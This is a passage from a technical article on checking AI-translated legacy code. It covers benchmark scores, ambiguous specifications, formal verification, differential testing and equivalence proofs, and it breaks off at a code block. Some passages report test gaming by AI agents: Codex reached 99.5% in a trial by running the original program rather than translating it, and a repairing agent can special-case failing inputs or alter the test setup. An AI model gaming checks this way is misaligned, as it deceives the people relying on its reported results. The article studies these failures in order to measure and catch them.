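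Neither Vals AI nor Li and colleagues report how many of the test failures were silent, but the build results suggest that compilers now catch very little. Compilers rejected most of the faulty translations in Pan and colleagues' 2023 study, but in RepoMod-Bench 83 of the 84 translations built successfully, even though every agent's average pass rate was below 50%. The comparison is rough because the 2023 models translated short programs and could not run a compiler, while agents can compile and correct their work before they submit it. People now use agents this way, however, so a successful build has become much weaker evidence of a good translation.

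Readable code isn't strong evidence of a faithful translation. Vals AI has a reviewer rate each command-line translation for readability, documentation, file structure and adherence to the language's usual style. The ratings are related to the pass rate, but the models that pass the most tests don't always write the cleanest code.

### Why the scores disagree

Program size affects scores most within RepoMod-Bench, but the way a benchmark combines its results can affect them just as much. Li and colleagues give every program equal weight, so the six tests of the 14-line program count as much as the 2,024 tests of uncrustify, a code formatter with 162,000 lines. By this method, the Claude Code agent scored 48.2%, the best of the four. If every test had equal weight instead, its score would be about 27%. Neither method is wrong. The first is more useful to someone with many small programs to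 migrate, though neither is much use to someone with one very large program.

A single mistake can also change an agent's average score. The syntax error in charcoal made its agent fail almost all the tests for one of the 21 programs, which lowered its overall score by nearly five points. Each agent attempted each program only once, so another run without that error could have changed the ranking.

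The agent software affects the score even when the model stays the same. GPT-5.2 scored 43.0% in the open-source agent OpenCode but 30.4% in OpenAI's own Codex. This gap is fairly convincing because it came mainly from seven programs. Opus 4.5 scored 48.2% in Claude Code and 42.0% in OpenCode, but two programs account for the whole difference, and one of them is tokei, with its wrong line counts. Li and colleagues conclude that agent design matters at least as much as the model, which seems a little stronger than the second comparison supports.

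The rules about what counts as a translation matter even more. In a preliminary trial on ten programs with no explicit rules against shortcuts, Codex scored 99.5%, mostly because its submissions ran the original program or used existing libraries. Only three of the ten were real translations. A score near 100% is therefore weak evidence of translation unless the benchmark checks how the program produces its output.

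Results on well-known programs may also overstate the models' ability. People have already published versions of some of these tools in the target language, and a model could have seen them in training. RepoMod-Bench's task for jq, a data-processing tool, is named partly after gojq, an existing Go version. Familiarity clearly isn't enough, since no agent passed more than 51% of the tests for jq. But a bank's private COBOL code has no published translation for a model to remember, so models could do worse on it than on popular tools.

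A score is less informative when the agent can see the tests, because the agent can keep editing until they pass without getting the rest of the program's behaviour right. Vals AI and Li and colleagues hide their tests, which lowers the scores but makes them a better guide to cases that nobody thought to check. A real migration team can usually give the agent the tests it has and let it compare its work with the running source program, which should produce better translations than the benchmarks suggest. To measure how much better, the team needs to keep some test cases hidden from the agent.

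The Legacy-Bench payroll program with the wrong health deduction passed 83% of its tests. It would have counted as an exact reproduction if the team had written only the tests it passed.

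## What if the source is a specification rather than a program?

A team migrating an old program can settle most doubts about its behaviour by running it. If the source is a written description, nobody can run it to find out what should happen when an amount is missing. The description may omit the case, describe it ambiguously or get it wrong. People tend to overlook the same cases that cause drift between SQL dialects, such as missing values, duplicates and ties.

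### One request, six answers

Suppose a manager asks for the "average order value per customer", and the database contains these orders:

| Customer | Order amounts |
|---|---|
| Ana | 80, 40, NULL |
| Ben | 30 |
| Cleo | No orders |

The shortest query uses only the table of orders:

```
SELECT customer_id, AVG(amount)
FROM orders GROUP BY customer_id;
```

It returns 60 for Ana, because AVG ignores NULLs, and 30 for Ben. Cleo is missing because she has no orders. Someone who wants every customer in the report might write this instead:

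```
SELECT c.id, AVG(COALESCE(o.amount, 0))
FROM customers c
LEFT JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id
GROUP BY c.id;
```

COALESCE replaces NULL with 0. Cleo now appears with an average of 0, but Ana's average falls from 60 to 40 because her missing amount is counted as 0. Writing `COALESCE(AVG(o.amount), 0)` instead would keep Ana's average at 60 and still show 0 for Cleo.

A query can ignore missing amounts or count them as zero. It can also leave out customers without orders, show them with NULL or show them with 0. These choices give six defensible results, and the right one depends on the business. If NULL means that nobody has agreed a price yet, ignoring it makes sense, but if it marks a free replacement, zero may be better. The manager may also have wanted a single figure, which could be 45 (the average of Ana's and Ben's averages) or 50 (the average of the three known amounts).

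If every customer had placed an order and every order had an amount, all six queries would return the same result, so tests on such data would not reveal the choice between them.

Stanford's course page recommends putting definitions into the request. Its template defines "active users" by the date they joined and "top users" as those with more than $500 of completed purchases. This helps, but the template then requests each user's "total revenue" without specifying whether unfinished purchases count.

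### Prose, formal specifications and code

An AI system can turn prose directly into code, as in the example above. It can also first write a formal specification, which states the requirements precisely enough for a machine to check, and then write code to meet it. A formal specification usually has preconditions, which define the permitted inputs, and postconditions, which define what must be true of the output. A program called a verifier can then confirm that the code meets the specification on every permitted input. But the verifier doesn't use the prose, so it can't detect mistakes made in translating it into the specification.

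Researchers mostly study this with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier; Verus, a verifier for the Rust language; and Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, measured the steps separately on 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust. GPT-5.5 had the best overall result of the ten models they tested:

| Task | GPT-5.5's success rate on the first attempt |
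|---|---|
| Prose to code | 97.51% |
| Prose to formal specification | 57.16% |
| Formal specification to code, without a proof | 77.44% |
| Proof that given code meets a given specification | 13.82% |
| Prose to specification, code and proof | 6.76% |

Proofs have since become much easier. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the benchmark's code and specifications into Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 then proved all 1,325 resulting theorems in about 35 hours, for $1,792. Lean is a different setting from Verus, but under the benchmark's original Verus rules, Opus 5.5 also proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs.

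Experts had already reviewed the specifications used for those proofs. Now that a typical proof costs about a dollar, most of the remaining risk lies in writing the specification. The 57.16% in the table may exaggerate that risk, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote correct specifications for only 22.56% of the VeriContest problems, with one attempt and no tools. It succeeded on 77.8% of 581 contest problems in *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), where models could read documentation, run the verifier and revise their work for up to 75 minutes. The problems differed too, but unfamiliar syntax probably accounts for many of the VeriContest failures.

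A model can solve a problem correctly in code and still write a faulty specification for it. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification, and found that the same model solved 153 of them correctly in Python.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give the example of a sorting specification that requires only ordered output. In Dafny, it could look like this, together with a program that meets it:

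```
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |output|
          ==> output[i] <= output[j]
{
  output := [];
}
```

The postcondition, which starts with `ensures`, requires that no number in the output is larger than a later one. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers in the wrong order, so the program meets the specification for every input.

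The specification doesn't require the output to contain the same elements as the input, and a requirement added to fix this can easily be too weak. If it required only the same length, a list of zeros would pass. If it required only the same set of values, the program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. Adding `ensures multiset(output) == multiset(input)` also requires each value to appear the same number of times. Bag semantics counts duplicates in query results in the same way.

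With both postconditions, a list of numbers has only one correct output. But if the program sorts customer records by name, two customers called Kim can still appear in either order. That may be fine, or another program may rely on the older account coming first.

### How often are formal specifications wrong?

In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) call a specification weak if two programs can meet it yet return different results for the same input. Their tool first tries to prove that the specification permits only one result for each input. If that fails, the tool changes the program, for example by swapping two elements or returning a default value. It then runs the altered programs that still meet the specification on up to 200 inputs, looking for a different result.

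One program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too large. Its specification requires only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 also satisfies it. The original program returns 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

Silva and colleagues found that 3,323 of 3,910 specifications (85%) were weak. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary practice, because most of the specifications came from VeriEquivBench, a benchmark whose creators had a language model write one strong and one deliberately weak specification for each problem. It is more revealing that, among that benchmark's files with a single method, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were in fact weak. In the other benchmark, Dafny-Synthesis, where people assigned the labels, 51 of 218 specifications were weak, including 19 labelled strong.

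A specification can also permit exactly one result and still be wrong. In an example from Amster and colleagues, the request is to remove the front element of a list, but the postcondition requires removing the last element. Silva and colleagues' test would rate this specification as strong.

Some programs pass a verifier because their specifications require almost nothing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system that generates code through Dafny, this time using Claude Opus 4.7. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. For these, Dafny checked basic properties such as termination, but not whether the program did the right thing.

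In Vempaty and colleagues' system, every program must have at least one postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Yet 11.48% of the verified programs in one Rust benchmark and 14.82% in another failed hidden tests. Faulty tests or mistakes in converting Dafny to Rust could explain some failures, but most seem more likely to come from wrong specifications.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in a much larger collection of 12,504 formal specifications, many of which language models had translated from other languages or from prose. Vericoding is the paper's name for generating proved code from formal specifications. In September 2025, nine models between them solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The Lean tasks included two existing benchmarks, and the models solved 25.4% of the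 189 tasks from Verina and 8.1% of the 161 from CLEVER.

Those success rates are out of date, but the researchers also read a random sample of the successful solutions. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that translated the original task poorly. So almost a quarter of the sampled proofs were valid but proved something other than what the task's author intended. Adding the prose description to the models' input did not improve their results on Verina. This is understandable, because a model only had to satisfy the formal specification, whether or not it matched the prose.

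### Wrong answers in text-to-SQL benchmarks

People make similar mistakes when they turn questions into queries. BIRD and Spider are benchmarks that test whether AI systems can write SQL from English questions. A system's query counts as correct if it returns the same result as a human annotator's query.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, used an AI agent to look for errors in two text-to-SQL benchmarks, and SQL experts made the final decisions. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and 76 of 121 in the August 2025 version of Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%). In both, about 58% of the faulty examples involved a misunderstanding of the database, such as joining tables in a way that duplicates rows. The question was ambiguous in 30% of BIRD's faulty examples and 24% of Spider's.

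One BIRD question is which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The database contains several French Grands Prix, and the question doesn't specify which one to use or whether to return the driver's name or identifier. The reference query also sorts lap times as text, which puts 11 minutes before 2 minutes.

To measure the effect on scores, Jin and colleagues took 100 random examples from the full BIRD development set, corrected 48 of them, and reran 16 systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader, Contextual-SQL, fell to seventh. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was only 0.32, where 1 would mean an identical order. With 100 questions, small differences between systems could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a 19-point rise.

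Another team corrected the whole development set by hand and changed 412 of its 1,534 examples (27%), according to *MCI-SQL* (2026). That is well below the 48% that Jin and colleagues corrected. The two teams may have disagreed about how unclear a question must be before it counts as an error. Either figure is high enough to affect other benchmarks, such as UNIQL, which Gao and colleagues built from the same 1,534 questions. Faulty reference answers may explain part of the models' low scores there.

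### Ways to check a specification

The simplest remedy is to ask the person who made the request. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes options ranging from clarifying only the most ambiguous parts of a request to writing a complete formal specification. To settle the six readings of the average order value, it would be enough to ask whether a missing amount counts as zero and how to show customers without orders. But someone has to notice that there is a choice, and the manager may not know why some amounts are missing.

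Researchers don't always have to choose one reading of a specification. Because natural language is ambiguous, *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) doesn't require a single authoritative translation. But a company that publishes a monthly figure has to pick one reading and keep to it.

It can be easier to choose between results than between queries. Each of the six readings gives a different result on the orders of Ana, Ben and Cleo, so a manager could pick one of the six results without knowing SQL. Jin and colleagues used the same idea to improve BIRD. In six of their 100 examples, a wrong query and a right one gave the same result on the existing data, so they changed the database. For the Grand Prix question, they added a lap of just over 11 minutes, which the faulty query sorts in the wrong place.

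Such examples only distinguish between readings that someone has thought of. If all six queries include cancelled orders, the manager will see six plausible tables and may not realize that all are wrong. Silva and colleagues' tool partly avoids this by searching for alternative programs automatically. Most people who saw a program that adds no rungs to a ladder would quickly realize that the specification needs work.

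Amster and colleagues translate the specification back into English. One model describes the specification without being given the original request, and a second model compares the description with the request. For the faulty list specification, the description mentioned removing the last element, and the second model flagged the conflict with "front". The researchers tested this on 362 Dafny examples, half of which were faulty, and all the faulty specifications had passed Dafny's verifier. They averaged the share of correct specifications accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected. Back-translation scored 93.1%, compared with 84.0% for a single model given both texts and 88.9% when that model was also given a checklist.

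The advantage shrinks with better models. In a variant where the second model also saw the specification, Gemini 3.7 Flash did about as well with a single call and the checklist. Back-translation also can't resolve an ambiguous request, because a faithful description of one reading may match the original wording.

The most direct check is to run a specification on outputs known to be right or wrong. *VERINA* (2025) first tries to prove that a generated specification is equivalent to a trusted one and uses test cases when the proof fails. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues produced wrong outputs mainly by introducing bugs into correct programs, then checked whether each postcondition rejected those outputs. They found 60 incomplete postconditions this way. One was for a program that returns the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The postcondition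 accepted the invalid positions −9 and −8.

Testing a specification on wrong outputs matters as much as testing it on right ones. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 76.6% when Agarwal and colleagues tested only whether specifications accepted valid inputs and correct outputs, but 57.8% when the specifications also had to reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of these invalid inputs and wrong outputs came from contestants who had tried to break each other's programs, so they covered mistakes people really make.

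Programming contests have official answers and thousands of people looking for errors. A new business report usually has neither, so someone who knows what the figures mean has to supply the right answers, including one for Cleo.

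## How does differential testing find drift, and what does it miss?

If the source program still runs, a tester can run it and the target on the same inputs and compare the results, without working out the right answers by hand. This is called differential testing. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how the computer maker DIGITAL used it on C compilers. The team generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared what the compiled programs printed. A computer could run millions of these tests, and people had to look only at the few where the results differed.

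McKeeman also recommended the method for replacing old software, where the new version has to behave like the old one. For a translation, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Build an environment for the source and one for the target, with the same starting data.
2. Generate inputs.
3. Run both programs on each input.
4. Normalize the outputs by removing differences that don't matter, such as the name of the machine.
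5. Compare what is left.
6. Shrink each failing input to the smallest one that still fails.
7. Repair the translation and run all the tests again.

A single input on which the results differ shows that the translation isn't equivalent to the original. Agreement is much weaker evidence because it covers only the inputs tested.

### Three incomes out of ten billion

Blain's example is a COBOL program that chooses a tax rate and, for simplicity, applies it to the whole income. The rate is 12% for incomes up to 47,150, 22% up to 100,525, 24% up to 191,950 and 32% above that. The program compares the income with each limit in turn, using `<=`.

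In a faulty Python translation, each `<=` has become `<`. Someone who earns exactly the amount at the top of a bracket now pays the next rate:

| Income | Tax in COBOL | Tax in Python | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47,150 | 5,658.00 | 10,373.00 | 4,715.00 |
| 100,525 | 22,115.50 | 24,126.00 | 2,010.50 |
| 191,950 | 46,068.00 | 61,424.00 | 15,356.00 |

The income field has eight digits before the decimal point and two after it, so it can hold 10¹⁰ different values. Only these three expose the mistake. If a fraction p of all inputs exposes drift and a tester picks n inputs at random, then:

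P(all n tests miss the drift) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is 3 in 10 billion. A million random tests would have a 99.97% chance of missing all three incomes, and therefore the mistake. The tester would need about 2.3 billion tests for a 50% chance of finding it.

How a tester picks inputs can matter far more than how many they pick. If a test generator produced only whole-dollar incomes up to $200,000, a million tests would hit the three thresholds about 15 times in total. A tester who reads the thresholds in the program needs only nine tests, one at each threshold, one a cent below it and one a cent above.

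Sometimes the range of random inputs excludes the faulty case. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, found an example in a compression program translated by the system Syzygy. Syzygy's developers reported that the translation passed a million random tests, with inputs of 10 to 10 million characters. For an empty input, which is outside that range, the C program writes a short closing block and the Rust program writes nothing.

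### Choosing inputs on purpose

Many testers try to reach every branch, meaning every possible outcome of each decision in the program. This shows which code the tests have not run, but it is weaker evidence that the code they have run is correct. For example, incomes of $30,000, $75,000, $150,000 and $300,000 reach all four branches of the tax program, but the faulty translation computes the correct tax for all four incomes.

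Symbolic execution finds inputs for branches that are hard to reach. It treats the input as an unknown and collects the conditions along one path through the program. To reach the 22% rate, for example, the income must be above 47,150 and at most 100,525. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical and arithmetic constraints can be satisfied, then supplies a value that meets these conditions. The solver could return 60,000 instead of a boundary value such as 100,525, so the tester should ask for boundary values explicitly.

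Mutation testing measures how good the tests are. The tester plants a fault in a copy of the translation, for instance by changing `<=` to `<`, and checks whether any test fails. If no test fails, the tests need another input.

For a database query, one input is a whole set of tables. Random rows may never contain the combination that separates two queries, so it is better to construct them. Take a table of customers and a table of orders:

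| Rows to include | Mistake they can expose |
|---|---|
| A customer with no orders | A left join that became an ordinary join |
| Two identical orders | UNION ALL that became UNION |
| Two orders that tie for last place in a top-ten list | A LIMIT with no rule for ties |
| An order with no amount | A missing amount counted as zero |
| An order with no customer | NOT IN that became NOT EXISTS |

Some of these rows expose drift only in combination. Suppose the source query uses NOT IN to find customers who don't appear in the orders table, and the translation uses NOT EXISTS. If an order has NULL as its customer, the source query returns nobody. If every customer has an order, the translation also returns nobody, and the test passes. The results differ only when the database contains both an order with a NULL customer and a customer with no orders.

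The same NULL can hide other mistakes. It makes the NOT IN query return no rows regardless of the rest of the query, so a translation that also lost a filter on region would still match. Xie and colleagues' automatic comparison missed an untranslated `||` because both engines returned an empty result. Testing on several small databases, some with NULLs and some without, is therefore safer than testing on one that contains every special case.

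### What automated test generators achieve

Entin and colleagues built SEDCoT, a system that translates COBOL to C and repairs the result. A language model writes the first translation. The compiler GnuCOBOL also converts the COBOL program into C that is hard to read but suitable for symbolic execution. SEDCoT gets some test inputs by symbolically executing this C code and others from a language model, then runs the original COBOL program to get the expected outputs. If the translation fails any tests, the model has up to three attempts to repair it.

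On 319 short programs, the average pass rate on hidden tests rose from 29–39% to 58–72%, depending on the model. No translation passed all of its roughly 500 hidden tests. The models were small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini, so newer ones would probably do better.

Repair using only symbolic execution reached pass rates of 59–66%, compared with 49–55% using only model-written tests, even though the model-written tests covered slightly more branches (about 52% against 47%). Entin and colleagues attribute the difference to the odd inputs that symbolic execution tends to produce, such as malformed data and unprintable characters. Their hidden tests contain many such inputs, so the advantage may be smaller on ordinary business data.

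*Automated Testing of COBOL to Java Transformation* (Hans, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that IBM built to check its own translations. It works on one COBOL paragraph at a time. The tool uses symbolic execution to choose the inputs, including the replies the paragraph would get from a database or another program. A debugger on a real mainframe sets these values, runs the paragraph and records the results. The tool then writes Java tests that expect the same results.

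The tests covered every branch in 43 of 51 COBOL paragraphs that had more than one path. They also did so in 92.8% of 94,524 paragraphs from IBM's compiler tests, but most of those had only one path. In one program, the tool found a COBOL loop that runs until a flag equals Y, but the Java version runs only while the flag equals N. A person would probably test only Y and N, and the two versions agree on both. The solver could also pick any other character, which would make the Java loop stop too early.

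In *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues (2026) test whole programs at American Express. Their Locksmith Loop runs a COBOL program and its Java translation with mocks, simple stand-ins for files, databases and other programs. It uses six methods to search for inputs and mock replies that reach new branches. For example, one covers every pair of values, and another learns which values tend to reach new branches.

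All six methods stopped making progress at about the same point. An AI agent then makes the same change to both programs so that the tests can reach the blocked code, for instance by overriding a value that would normally come from a file. The loop keeps the change only if it reaches new branches and the two programs still agree. On a production-like program of 4,114 lines, input search reached 110 of the 142 paragraphs, and the forced changes reached another 25. The tests covered 397 of 432 branches (91.90%).

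The agent repaired the translator when a test failed, so the final agreement on all 166 tests is limited evidence that the translation is correct. The forced changes may also create situations that never occur in real use. The remaining branches mostly needed a precise sequence of replies from several files and databases.

### Planted faults that the tests missed

A later study from American Express gives a better idea of what such tests can miss. In *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration*, Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues (2026) tested a 33,429-line program. Their method finds values that reach a branch within one COBOL paragraph, works backwards to an input for the whole program, and runs the program to confirm that the input reaches the branch. The resulting 849 tests took about 12 minutes to run and covered 78.1% of the branches, leaving 21.9% untested.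 They helped to expose 61 defects in the Java code. After the repairs, the COBOL and Java versions agreed on all 849 tests.

The researchers then planted 450 faults in the Java code, one at a time. The tests caught 214 of them (47.6%). This table covers the 379 faults in code that at least one test reached:

| Planted fault | Reached | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted file write | 43 | 43 |
| Deleted call to a paragraph | 40 | 40 |
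| Reversed condition | 42 | 39 |
| Deleted assignment | 38 | 26 |
| Changed comparison operator | 43 | 22 |
| Shifted position of overlapping fields | 19 | 6 |
| Array position off by one | 37 | 11 |
| AND swapped with OR | 45 | 13 |
| Changed sign in packed decimal | 37 | 6 |
| Changed rounding or precision | 35 | 0 |

The tests caught nearly every fault that removed a step or reversed a decision. They did much worse on faults that depend on particular values, and they caught none of the changes to rounding or precision. Of the 32 missed faults that the researchers examined, six made no difference to the program's behaviour. The other 26 did, but no test that reached the faulty line used values that would reveal the fault. Covering more branches wouldn't have helped with those 26.

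### A test harness for Fortran

Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026) describes a project to translate a European energy operator's simulator of underground reservoirs from Fortran 77 to C++. The program had 300,000 lines and no test suite. Before translating anything, the team added code to the Fortran program to save its state at chosen points. The C++ tests loaded a saved state, ran the new module and compared its numbers with the Fortran program's.

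The client's engineers chose which intermediate values to check in addition to the final results. Checking intermediate values locates an error close to its cause and catches two errors that later cancel each other out. Agents then translated the first 40,000 lines in modules of up to about 10,000 lines, and people reviewed the changes.

A test that starts from a saved Fortran state can miss errors that build up slowly. If each C++ module adds a tiny error, every module may pass on its own while a 30-year simulation drifts noticeably. Comparing the final results of long runs catches this drift. The project shows that the approach is practical, but Mistral, which sells this kind of work, doesn't report how many errors the harness found, so it's unclear how much the approach catches.

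### How the other steps can hide drift

Differential testing can miss drift when the test environment lacks relevant differences between the old and new platforms. In the study of the 33,429-line program, Ferenczi and colleagues ran the COBOL code with GnuCOBOL on an ordinary computer, and warn that this could hide a mismatch between ASCII and EBCDIC. Both programs could then sort digits before letters, and the report that prints two subtotals for branch 15 would pass. The Locksmith setup replaced older databases with PostgreSQL, so it couldn't expose differences between those databases and PostgreSQL.

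The environment also includes settings. McKeeman's team generated random compiler options as well as random programs, and the first such test showed that one compiler couldn't compile its own header files. A migration team could vary MySQL's `PIPES_AS_CONCAT` or COBOL's TRUNC option, at least over the values in use.

Some services are hard to imitate. A COBOL program can react differently to each database error code, such as the one for "no rows found". The Java translations that Hans and colleagues tested receive a general exception instead, so the tests can't always make the Java code follow the matching path.

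Resetting the data before each test makes failures easy to reproduce, but it hides drift that appears only after earlier runs have changed the data. For example, the payroll field holds at most 9,999.99. If every test starts with the year's pay at zero and adds one month's salary of 2,000, the field never overflows. A test that runs twelve months in a row exposes the difference in the fifth month, when the total reaches 10,000.

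Normalization is riskier because it deliberately discards information:

| Before comparing, the tester | Source output | Target output | Both become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the rows | Task 2, task 1 | Task 1, task 2 | Task 1, task 2 |
| Rounds to four decimal places | 0.0000333333 | 0.000033 | 0.0000 |
| Removes spaces at the end | "AB" and two spaces | "AB" | "AB" |

Each of these can be sensible or a serious mistake. Sorting is fine unless the source query has an ORDER BY. Then the tester should keep the order and allow only tied rows to change places. Removing spaces is harmless in screen output, but in a fixed-width file it can hide a shift in every later field.

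McKeeman's team printed only a few digits of each decimal number because rounding differences were "uninteresting" to people testing compilers, but those differences would matter to a bank. Scientific programs often need some tolerance for them, and *Kaizen* (2026), a tool for testing translated programs that run on many processors, lets the tester choose how much.

The translation that left out ROUNDED would pass a test with a tolerance of one cent, although it costs the bank's customers $5,000 a month. Adding up the signed differences would reveal the error, because harmless rounding errors tend to cancel out across a million accounts, while these all have the same sign.

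Some programs' output varies from run to run because of the clock, a random number, a tie or undefined behaviour, so a difference between the original and the translation may not be drift. For the 33,429-line program, Ferenczi and colleagues accepted a test only if the COBOL code behaved identically in two runs. Hassnain ignored differences on inputs for which the C program's behaviour is undefined. These rules prevent false alarms but leave some behaviour untested, including accidental behaviour that users may depend on. Fixing the clock makes results repeatable, but if the tester fixes it at 10 a.m. in New York, the local and UTC dates are the same, so the test can't catch a translation that uses one instead of the other.

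The comparison may also leave out part of the output. For one IBM paragraph with 42 program outputs, the Java tests checked only seven values. A COBOL variable can become a local variable in Java, where the test can't read it. In the study of the 33,429-line program, the tests checked that 36,362 file writes took place but not the data written.

Shrinking a failing input makes the cause easier to see. McKeeman's tool typically reduced programs of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines. But the shorter input may fail for a different reason. In an example from Entin and colleagues, a program crashes on "abc" because of one bug and on "ab" because of another. Shrinking "abc" to "ab" produces an input that no longer reveals the first bug. SEDCoT therefore uses full inputs in the early repair rounds and shrinks them only for the last one. Without any shrinking, its pass rates fell from 58–72% to 48–59%.

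An agent repairing a translation can make it pass the tests without correcting the underlying error. If a test fails at an income of $191,950, the agent could add a special case for that amount and leave the other two thresholds wrong. It could also change the test setup instead of the translation. In the study of the 33,429-line program, 8 of the 69 lasting repairs changed the COBOL test version, the mocks or the recording code. An author reviewed these 8, which seems a sensible rule for any change to the reference.

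### How often checks accept faulty translations

Hassnain surveyed 34 systems that use language models to translate C to Rust, and retested the 11 that had published both the C and the Rust code in runnable form. All 11 had published faulty translations, with 160 defects in total. Of these, 93 caused wrong output or a crash on ordinary inputs.

The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of these, the checks had never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect. In one case, a function that calculates hexagonal numbers returned 9 instead of 15 for the input 3.

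In three of the other five cases, the check ran a suitable input but compared only part of the result. One test printed a failure message, but the check read only the exit code, which indicated success. Another check passed compressed files through a recovery tool before comparing them, which hid 5,000 stray zero bytes at the start of each file. The normal decompression program rejects files that start with those bytes.

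Checks that compared the full output on a suitable input generally worked, so the main weakness seems to be the choice of inputs, at least for C and Rust. Hassnain's count is probably too low, since the retests caught between 20% and 91% of deliberately planted faults, depending on the system. Of the 25 surveyed systems that run tests during repair, only six have reported results on inputs that the repair process had never used.

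### Tests written by the model that made the mistake

Teams often ask a language model to write the tests as well as the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models and asked the models for tests. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written without it. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that when models were given faulty code, only 2.98% of the tests they wrote failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. Many tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the corrected version, with the faulty result as the expected answer.

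Predicting the correct output appears to be harder than finding inputs that trigger a fault. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), researchers gave models inputs known to trigger the faults and a description of the intended behaviour, but the resulting tests still detected at most about 30% of the faults.

Differential testing avoids much of this problem because the source program supplies the expected outputs. *Coding Triangle* (2025) measured how far a model's own tests overstate its success. When the model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its solutions scored up to 40% higher than on the official tests, but the gap was at most 5% when a correct solution supplied the outputs. These were programming-contest problems, but the results suggest fairly clearly that in a migration, a model may propose inputs but the old program should produce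 the expected outputs.

The test inputs can still leave out the same cases that the translator got wrong. His2Trans, one of the systems that Hassnain retested, ran 14 tests of its own on a small text library. Its translation of one function ignored the length argument, so a request to add one letter of "hello" added the whole word. None of the 14 tests called that function, but one of the library's original tests does, and the Rust version fails it.

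### Running both systems on live data

Before switching over, a team can run both systems on real work. The old system's results are still the ones used, but the new system receives a copy of each input, and a program compares the results every day. Ferenczi and colleagues note that teams often have to run both systems until they are confident enough to move traffic to the new one.

Such a parallel run uses the real mainframe, with its compiler options, files and databases. It also includes inputs that nobody thought to test and lets data build up. Because the application keeps creating accounts during the run, it could catch the Oracle account with an empty status, which a comparison of copied data misses.

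The new system must not pay anyone twice, so the team has to disconnect it from payments, letters and other outside effects, which leaves those connections untested. The team also has to explain the differences it finds. McKeeman reports that developers who already had many known bugs did not welcome a machine that found more, and they probably wouldn't welcome a daily list of thousands of harmless mismatches either.

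The main limitation of differential testing is that it can miss rare cases. Suppose both systems process 100,000 transactions a day for 60 days, or 6 million transactions. Drift that affects one transaction in a million should appear about six times, but drift that affects one in 100 million has a 94% chance of not appearing at all. Some cases occur only on certain dates, and a run from March to May includes no year-end closing and no 29 February. The team can test rare cases like these on separate copies of both systems by moving the clock to 31 December, setting the next ticket number to 9999 and entering a taxpayer who earns exactly $191,950.

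## What does an equivalence proof establish?

An equivalence proof covers every permitted input, including the one transaction in 100 million that a parallel run would probably miss, whereas testing can only sample a program's inputs, however long it runs. But the proof is about a mathematical model of the two programs, and a model can leave out something the real programs do.

### Why no method settles every case

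No method can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. Suppose one could, and consider any program P that needs no input. Program A runs P, throws away its output and then prints "done", while program B prints "done" immediately. A and B are equivalent exactly when P finishes. The method could therefore decide whether any such program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

SQL equivalence is also undecidable, as Ding, Wang and colleagues note in *Bound to be Complete* (2026). Ordinary SQL queries always finish, so the difficulty lies in the number of possible databases. A computer could run both queries on every database, starting with the smallest, and would eventually find a counterexample if one exists. If none exists, the search would never end, and no general rule says when it can safely stop.

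Equivalence is easier to check for simple queries. *Verifying SQL Queries using Theories of Tables and Relations* (2024) covers conjunctive queries, which only join tables, pick columns and test values for equality. If duplicate rows are ignored, a computer can always decide whether two such queries are equivalent, although the time needed may grow very quickly with their length.

For the rest of SQL, no tool can settle every case. A prover looks for an argument that covers databases of any size, and may fail to find one even when the queries are equivalent. A bounded checker searches all databases up to a chosen size, so it can miss a difference that appears only in a larger one.

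### Checking one translation at a time

CompCert, Leroy's compiler for C, comes with a proof that covers every program it translates. In 1998 Amir Pnueli and colleagues proposed a less demanding approach called translation validation, which checks each translation separately and needs no proof about the translator. Alive2, a current example, checks individual optimizations in the LLVM compiler framework and has found bugs there. The approach suits language models, because a model has no fixed rules to prove correct and may translate the same program differently each time.

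The tax-bracket program, whose faulty Python translation has `<` in place of `<=`, shows how it works. Let x be the income in both programs, somewhere between 0 and 10 million. Each program then becomes a formula:

```
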